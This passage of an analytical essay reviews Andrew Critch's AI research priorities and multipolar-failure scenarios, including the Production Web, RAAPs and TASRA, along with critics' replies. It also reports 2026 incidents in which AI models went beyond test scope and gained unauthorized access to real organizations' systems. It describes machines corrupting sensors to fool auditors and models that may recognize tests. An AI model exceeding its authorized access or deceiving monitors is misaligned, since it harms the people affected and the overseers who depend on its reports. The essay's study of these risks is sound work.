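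Preference learning, for instance, means learning what people want in a form that can guide an AI system. Critch expects companies to use it to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on advertisements. He expects robustness research to mostly help companies roll out AI sooner, and says people in the field seldom think at length about the society that will receive it. He gives both areas a 1. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems to deal with one another, gets a 2 because its most likely use is running fleets of fast-moving machines. Critch likes the part of it that gets separately trained systems to cooperate, but worries that they might cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

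Critch gives interpretability 8 for three reasons. Developers who understand their systems will misjudge them less often. Outsiders can hold a system and its designers to account for the principles built into it, perhaps before they cause harm. And rival companies or countries that can see into each other's systems may find it easier to sign treaties. Critch suspects the third benefit may prove the most important, and cites work in game theory, some of it his own, in which some transparency helps players cooperate.

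Critch's case for accountability compares machine learning systems, which are black boxes to their makers, to technology companies, which are black boxes to everyone else. Critch points out that most pharmaceutical companies are not allowed to make synthetic viruses, and that those with permission must follow standard safety protocols and submit to outside audits. In 2020 no comparable rule applied to a company developing a misaligned superintelligence in a private laboratory. Critch hopes that researchers who are uneasy about black-box products will become uneasy about black-box companies. This is a rather indirect justification for a score of 8. Critch allows that the change may not happen, in which case automated ways of holding AI services to account would still be useful. The educational value is only 3 because there was so little technical work to learn from.

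Fairness scores 6 partly because it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. Human-robot interaction also scores 6, because it forces researchers to think about real people, though some of them study how to deceive people. Side-effect minimization scores 4 because the field mostly studies accidents that hurt a system's own user, and Critch cares more about harm to outsiders.

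### Agent foundations and a million safe operations

Agent foundations has the highest educational value in the table but a helpfulness score of only 3. Raemon, reviewing Critch's post, found this confusing, because the table doesn't distinguish fields that do little from fields that could do a lot of good and a lot of harm. Agent foundations is the second kind. Critch thinks a very good theory of decisions could help advertisers control public opinion, or help someone build a powerful decision-making system that is incompatible with human existence. The theory could also help a great deal if researchers applied it to interpretability, fairness, social choice or accountability.

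Agents are worth studying closely because there will be so many of them. Critch lists operations that might each happen a million times, such as a person delegating a task to an AI system, an AI system upgrading another one, or two AI systems interacting in a way that affects bystanders. Suppose that none of the million can be allowed to cause a catastrophe. If each is safe with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is *p* to the millionth power. For that chance to be 55%, *p* has to be about 99.99994%, which allows roughly six failures in ten million operations.

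As with the survival conditions in the human fragility argument, the answer changes a lot if failures occur together. In the extreme case, one model carries out all million operations and they are either all safe or all unsafe, so 55% confidence that one is safe is also 55% confidence that they all are. Real systems presumably fall between this case and fully independent failures, since copies of a model share its flaws but are used in different circumstances.

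Critch applies the same reasoning to harms that accumulate, such as pollution. To stay under 100 units of destruction over a million operations, each may cause 0.0001 units on average. (The post has 0.00001, which seems to be a slip.)

Testing alone won't get anyone close to these figures. If a system passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, a bound 5,000 times too high. Even that bound assumes that conditions stay as they were during the trials. Critch says that the problem of knowing whether something that was safe 1,000 times in a controlled setting will be safe a million times in a changing one is a special case of out-of-distribution robustness.

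In a comment on the post, Christiano found it odd that Critch gave robustness research 1 out of 10, since the field's goal is basically to make sure that a system keeps a property that developers can test only during training. He suggested that Critch might have thought testing for the property was the hard part. He said many people have the opposite intuition, and expect much of the harm from AI to come from behavior that developers would have recognized as bad if they had seen it in training.

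### Does reliability research only bring deployment forward?

In giving robustness a low score, Critch assumed that companies release a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability. Better research then lets them release the system sooner but doesn't make it more reliable at release. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when its reliability and speed add up to some total. In that case, better research makes the released system more reliable and somewhat slower.

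As a made-up example, suppose a system scores 5 for both reliability and speed, and each score rises by one point a year. A discovery now adds two points to reliability.

| Release rule | Without the discovery | With the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 8 | Release in 3 years, reliability 8 | Release in 1 year, reliability 8 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 16 | Release in 3 years, reliability 8 | Release in 2 years, reliability 9 |

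Release comes sooner under both rules, so Christiano's model still has the drawback that worries Critch. It also adds a benefit, and whether that outweighs the drawback depends on how much society would do with the extra time.

Critch replied in 2021 that the first rule was more or less what he meant. He thinks reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. His claim was that robustness research doesn't do much directly for humanity's long-term fate, not that people should fear it or stop discussing it.

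Critch's rule seems about right for failures that a company can see before release. A firm will hold back a product that keeps crashing, so whoever fixes the crashes brings the release forward. But a failure that doesn't show up before release can't delay it. Research that exposes or prevents such failures makes the released system safer under either rule, and exposing them might well delay the release. Much of what people fear from advanced AI is failures that wouldn't show up before release, so a score of 1 for the whole field looks too low.

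### Objections to the criterion

Several commenters accepted that research should serve governance demands but still disagreed with the ranking. One of them, Rohin Shah, expected most demands to take the form "please make your AI systems satisfy property P", where P is a vague phrase such as "be fair". A developer would first have to work out which behavior satisfies P. The developer would then have to train the system toward that behavior, a step that Shah calls the specification problem and that covers much of preference learning. Finally, the developer would need robustness methods to ensure that the system satisfies P in every situation. Shah expected this approach to work within a decade for, say, ensuring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

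If Shah is right, the two areas at the bottom of the table are among the best tools for achieving what Critch most wants. Nisan made the related point that better alignment techniques could legitimize the demand that companies not sell products that do things no one wants. Critch could answer that companies will develop these tools anyway, which would justify the areas' low neglect scores but wouldn't make the tools any less helpful.

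Daniel Filan objected to the demands themselves. He argued that many demands for accountability are unjust and do little for existential safety. For example, established companies often capture their regulator, which then treats them leniently and is too strict with newcomers. Filan also disliked Critch's praise for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Critch had called the law valuable, despite its flaws, because it set a first position for humanity, at least in Europe, in bargaining over how companies use data. Filan replied that the European Union isn't the same as the people of Europe. A corporate board keeps a company in line with some interests of some people, and EU regulation keeps it in line with other interests of other people, so he thought one should ask whether the change is an improvement.

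Filan conceded that, for existential safety, letting more people make demands of AI companies is probably better than leaving those demands to boards and employees. Nearly everyone values survival, and outsiders may be less biased about how dangerous a company's technology is.

Critch answered that the GDPR is good because it gets governments to start deciding what companies may design their systems to reason about. He said restrictions on using the data to manipulate people could come later. He also values fairness research because people fight less when things are fairer, even if the field hasn't settled on the best definition of fairness. He agreed with Filan that researchers should work on legitimate demands and shouldn't assume that demands are usually legitimate.

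Koen Holtman questioned whether oversight depended on new research. Holtman had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of it containing AI. Such a company must document every step of development and quality assurance. The regulator can audit these records and keep the product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Holtman argued that governments could apply the same rules to other powerful AI systems without any technical innovation. Holtman therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did, and ranked areas with no low-tech substitute higher, such as corrigibility (building systems that let people correct them), which isn't in the table. Critch's comparison with pharmaceutical companies tends to support Holtman's view, since certification, protocols and audits are mostly procedure.

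### Have incentives solved single/single alignment?

The forecast that preference learning would have a neglect score of 0 by 2030 relied on commercial incentives, and Critch dismissed extra work on alignment for much the same reasons. For a while this reasoning seemed to hold up. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

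The evidence from 2026 is worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

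Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. These are harder to interpret because the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In all five cases the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four.

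Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document. In a review for the evaluation group METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the "low" rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That basis for the rating will weaken as the models improve. Anthropic itself acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behavior in tests less reassuring.

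So incentives had produced models that customers would pay for, but an outside reviewer could not call them safe on the strength of their alignment. This is close to what Nisan had feared in 2020. Still, incentives have helped somewhat. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, mentions that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after the year's incidents. This also gives some support to Critch's view that reliability is what holds companies back, and it means that a quick fix would let them speed up again.

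### Outside auditors

Critch's demand that technology companies submit to outside audits, as pharmaceutical companies do, has partly been met. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

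Some outside assessment had begun earlier. In October 2025 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

It's hard to credit interpretability or accountability research with much of this. Hiring an auditor and convening a committee take no new computer science, so Holtman seems to have been right about what it takes to start audits. But Critch seems to have been right that auditors need technical research to find out much. Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an increasingly powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training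 has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

Some of the obstacles aren't technical. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. For the October review of the risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Better interpretability tools wouldn't change who gets to publish what. Filan had this sort of problem in mind in saying that the structure of governance matters more than the number of participants.

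Critch expected the neglect score for interpretability to fall from 6 to 2 by 2030, as companies found that understanding their systems helped them develop products faster. If Cotra is right about the lack of settled methods, interpretability still had a long way to go in September 2026, because a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings would give auditors the kind of test they lack. The demand Critch anticipated for computational social choice has yet to appear in the White House's deadlines, which cover safety teams, auditors, controls and board reviews but don't require companies to find out what the public wants from their models.

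## 2021 to 2026: multipolar failure and societal-scale risks

In March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which added the extinction scenarios missing from the November post. Forecasters call a future "multipolar" if it has several AI-enabled powers and "unipolar" if a single power dominates. In each of Critch's scenarios humanity dies out, and no single person, company or AI system is the cause.

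### The Production Web

The main story goes as follows.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into assistants for managers, who find that the software can run their staff for them.
2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at every level, sometimes even chief executives.
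3. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join up with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without input from any company outside it. Within a few years most of these companies have no human workers left. The severance packages are very generous.
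4. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to persuade a court that anyone has suffered harm.
5. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
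6. The companies no longer need to please anyone. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to relax theirs too or lose influence.

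A faster version takes about two years. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its new digital currency, and developers use it to build automated organizations that broker deals for a cut of the profits. By the end of the first year these organizations are building 100,000 free houses a day, which makes them very popular. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

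### What "agent-agnostic" means

Critch calls what these stories share a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, which is a process in a group of agents that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

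In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes it as a control loop that keeps eliminating slower ways of producing things, and humans are one of the slower ways. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, commented as tkgilbert that it suits cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the particular firms filling them do. One would then look for monopolies or unions, and consider whether the industry is likely to capture its regulator.

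The extinction can therefore be explained by the contributions of many individual agents, or by competitive pressure that produced processes that gradually excluded humans. Critch considers these explanations compatible, as chemistry and biology are when they describe the same body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every agent a strong enough preference against human extinction. The second suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary. He leaves open what level of pressure would be tolerable, and says that people should be able to acknowledge a problem before anyone has a convincing solution.

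A shorter story shows why Critch wants to do more than fix the agents. Two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens annihilation if attacked. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. It makes little difference whether the system retaliates automatically or a human officer retaliates after reading its false report. A more reliable detector would help, and so would a way for the countries to de-escalate.

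The three slow versions of the Production Web are less useful for judging how likely any of this is. They end the same way because Critch wrote them to, so they illustrate what robustness would look like but don't show that real economies have it. One reader, who made everyone they mentored study the post, still thought it assumed too much efficiency, since large companies can survive for a long time without being efficient and customers may revolt against automation.

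### "Plurality" and "majority"

Around the time he published these stories, Critch wrote in a reply to Christiano that he put "the plurality" of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems having objectives misaligned with their users or creators. In a reply to Kosoy from the same period, he wrote that unsafe RAAPs made up "the majority" of his probability of human extinction from transformative AI.

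The first statement is about existential failure and the second is about extinction. The second sounds stronger because a plurality, the largest share, can be well under half, but it doesn't mean that most extinction risk would remain if every system were aligned. An unsafe RAAP can include misaligned systems, for instance when companies race to release systems they haven't made safe.

Critch also estimated at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom this century in which two or more cultures progressively give up control of their technology until humans die out involuntarily, and at most about a 3% chance of a unipolar takeover. Both figures had fallen significantly over about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting pressure on the industry. Critch was dividing the risk by how many powers are involved, which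 again is different from dividing it by whether the systems are aligned. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had joined the discussion, pointed out that a robot rebellion could easily involve software from several companies or countries.

### Would an aligned company do this to its shareholders?

Christiano didn't see why a company aligned with its shareholders would end up maximizing production. He agreed that competition would push it to automate, trade quickly and reinvest most of its earnings, but an aligned company could do all of that and still pay its shareholders when they wanted the money. An aligned AI chief executive would explain the situation to the board while there was still time to act. If oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure it for people as the machines in the story work to secure electricity.

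The story as written supports Christiano. Critch says the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that were tuned early on to yield productive business practices, which is a fairly standard description of a misaligned system.

Critch replied that he thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and that rounding a number close to 1 up to 1 is dangerous because even rare failures add up over a million decisions. He then added a step that the story had left out. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to go ahead without them. It may warn the board that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, but they tell it to proceed anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they fail to agree to stop, perhaps because of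 antitrust law.

Gilbert thought the most likely route to multipolar failure was a market failure that might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI firms. But Critch's boards need to agree with their competitors to slow down, which antitrust law may forbid. Someone who accepts the diagnosis could therefore want antitrust law to be stricter about monopolies and more lenient about safety agreements.

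The new step didn't satisfy Christiano. He calls a system misaligned if it keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting further from what the owner really wants, and he regards such systems as a central example of what alignment research is for. He also thought the story conflicted with Critch's earlier claim that reliability dominates decisions about deployment, since its boards accept less reliable systems in return for speed. Critch answered that companies only require a system to be reliable enough to maintain or increase their competitive advantage, which is a much lower bar than being safe for humanity.

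### What it costs to look after people

Christiano's other argument used a numerical example in which one group saves 95% of its income, because it spends more on human needs, while everyone else saves 99%. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. On the simplest model, in which wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share is multiplied by 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69, so the loss is closer to a third. Either way, the group would still be vastly richer than when it started. Keeping people alive and comfortable would cost a small fraction of such an economy, so competition alone would take a very long time to leave them without enough to live on.

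Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but he worried about the early period. Suppose the cultures of two countries both want to preserve human values, but a subculture in one cares more about efficient business. It makes its country more productive, too subtly at first to alarm anyone. The other country then develops a similar subculture to keep up. The two subcultures share simple goals, so they may deal with each other more easily than their parent cultures do.

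Christiano asked why the subculture would gain an advantage, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later. He also asked for a concrete example of the cooperation Critch meant. If the United States and China both make widgets, an American company that freely shares its methods with Chinese companies loses money, and competition will tend to eliminate it. Critch answered that highly automated companies would negotiate more creatively, so that even two monopolies might agree to charge each other less where both gained. But companies that serve their shareholders would want to make such deals too, and Critch didn't show why companies with less regard for human life would be better at making them.

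Shulman objected that a handful of governments could force a slowdown and still stay ahead of everyone else. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. Shulman also argued that leaders would have reason to act if their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching extermination. They would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and they invade small countries for much less serious reasons. Another commenter raised the case of advisers that honestly but wrongly think automatic military threats are safe. Shulman thought AI powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal could probably forecast that risk.

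Rohin Shah summarized the story as plausible only if both alignment and coordination fail, and Critch agreed. Shah guessed that an extra technical researcher would do more good working on alignment, but thought that the researcher's own interests mattered more than this difference. Critch was enthusiastic about that too. He said he wanted newcomers to consider the neglected problems, but wasn't asking alignment researchers to quit. He would change his mind if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want.

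The remaining disagreement depends on how much competitive advantage companies give up by looking after human interests. Critch assumes the loss is significant, because someone has to keep checking what people want, and people are slow. If so, each company needs some assurance that the others will be careful before it can be careful without falling behind. Christiano assumes that a well-aligned system could work at nearly full speed without drifting from what people want, so the loss is small, and alignment research is the best way to reduce it. On the evidence in the exchange, Christiano's argument about extinction is stronger. Critch's case is stronger for the years before alignment is that good, when company boards would have to choose between speed and supervision.

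Christiano had written a similar story a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), people can no longer understand what automated factories and armies are doing, so they judge them by results. Whenever a system is caught cheating, they add more sensors and auditors. Eventually the machines corrupt the sensors, every report looks perfect, and humans are dead or powerless. Critch said this was very much the kind of future he was most worried about. But Christiano considers every machine in it misaligned, because each one is trying to make things look good rather than give people what they want.

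### TASRA: sorting risks by who is responsible

In June 2023 Critch returned to the subject in a paper with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI. Critch presented it partly as a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong. *TASRA* (2023), short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", classifies risks by accountability. It distinguishes six types based on whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified, and whether they are acting deliberately.

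| Type in *TASRA* | What goes wrong | Closest type in ARCHES |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single institution is mainly responsible for the technology | 1a, uncoordinated development |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators didn't foresee a large effect on society | 1b, unrecognized prepotence |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators wanted a large effect and wrongly thought it would be good | 1c, unrecognized misalignment |
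| 4. Willful indifference | The creators allow harm as a side effect of something else they want | 1e, voluntary deployment |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals use AI to do harm | 1e, voluntary deployment |
| 6. State weaponization | States use AI to do harm, for example in war | 1e, voluntary deployment |

Critch and Russell keep the decision tree from ARCHES and its opening question about responsibility. They drop prepotence and widen the scope from extinction to any societal-scale harm. They also split voluntary deployment into three types, which makes sense because a careless company, a criminal gang and an army call for different laws. Involuntary deployment no longer has its own type.

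In "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", one of the stories for type 1, scientists release an algorithm that answers questions about people from publicly available data. Employers ask it whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't get jobs, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. Police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and it directs them to the unemployed. People discuss the arrests on social media, the algorithm learns from what they write, and those arrested find it even harder to get work.

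This is a better example of Critch's thesis than the Production Web. The algorithm answers the question its users ask, and its answers may even be accurate, since acting on them helps to make them true. Making it serve each employer better wouldn't break the cycle. But the people it harms are a minority, and the harm is far short of extinction. Critch and Russell rely on analogies to extend the argument to all of humanity. Colonies have become independent enough to revolt against their founding countries, and the fossil fuel industry is very hard to shut down although humans built it. These analogies make it easier to believe that people could lose control of an industry, but they are little help in estimating how likely that industry would be to kill everyone.

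*TASRA* also retells the Production Web. In this version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software has learned by imitating human business leaders. Near the end, people have to decide when and how to shut the companies down. In the best case they succeed but still suffer decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine. Christiano's objection still applies, because software that has learned to imitate ambitious executives may not pursue what the shareholders want.

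### What an exhaustive list can establish

Critch and Russell took their method from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. If the branches at each step cover all the possibilities, every failure must fall under one of them. Type 1 covers failures that a list based on the creators' intentions would miss, because there may be no single creator. They criticize a 2015 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for overlooking this possibility.

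They also acknowledge that an exhaustive list of risks proves little. Sorting all AI disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would produce a complete but useless list. A complete list also doesn't show how likely each type of disaster is.

The order of the questions also affects how a story is classified. The Production Web belongs to type 1 because no institution is responsible for the whole of it, and would stay there even if every company's software were badly misaligned. Someone who asked about alignment first could build an equally exhaustive tree and file the same story under misalignment. *TASRA* therefore can't settle the argument with Christiano. Its main practical use is reminding regulators to look for harms with no obvious culprit. Critch and Russell argue that auditing individual companies won't be enough and regulators will eventually need to see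 how computing systems interact on a global scale. The auditors that six American companies agreed to hire in December 2026 will look at one company at a time.

### After 2023

Critch has since applied the argument to safety research more generally. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argued that no technical field, including alignment and safety, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people use its results, so researchers need some idea of how society will apply their work. Later that year, in a post about his move into health technology, he used the term "industrial dehumanization" for industries automating until they no longer need people. He hoped that industries such as health care, which exist to care for people, could counter it.

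David Krueger, Critch's 2020 co-author, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper led by Jan Kulveit that takes up a closely related idea. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and voting and consumer choice have less influence. When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it faster in others, because wealth buys political influence and politics shapes the economy.

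This mechanism is more convincing than the one in the Production Web, since it doesn't require ruthless companies to outcompete kinder ones. Shulman's objection also applies only partly to it. He relied on leaders wanting to save their own lives, which is a good reason to expect them to prevent extinction, but a weaker reason to expect them to prevent a future in which they do well and most other people no longer matter. But ordinary people with aligned AI advisers might see this coming and vote against it while their votes still counted, so alignment would help here too.

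In 2021 Critch predicted that researchers concerned with existential risk would neglect problems involving many people and many AI systems for at least another three to five years. More work on these problems appeared toward the end of that period. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Critch's accidental war is a case of conflict, and his worry that AI systems might learn to cooperate and leave humans out is a case of collusion. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a group of narrower agents with complementary skills. This scenario resembles the ARCHES example of two harmless products that become dangerous in combination. The paper proposes controlled markets where such agents could trade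 under supervision.

Similar ideas don't show that these researchers got them from Critch, since economists and computer scientists were studying groups of agents long before ARCHES. The same is true of Michael Nielsen, who argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Critch's position in November 2020 was similar, but Nielsen is mainly concerned with the raw power that superintelligence would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to build, which could be a problem even with very little economic competition.
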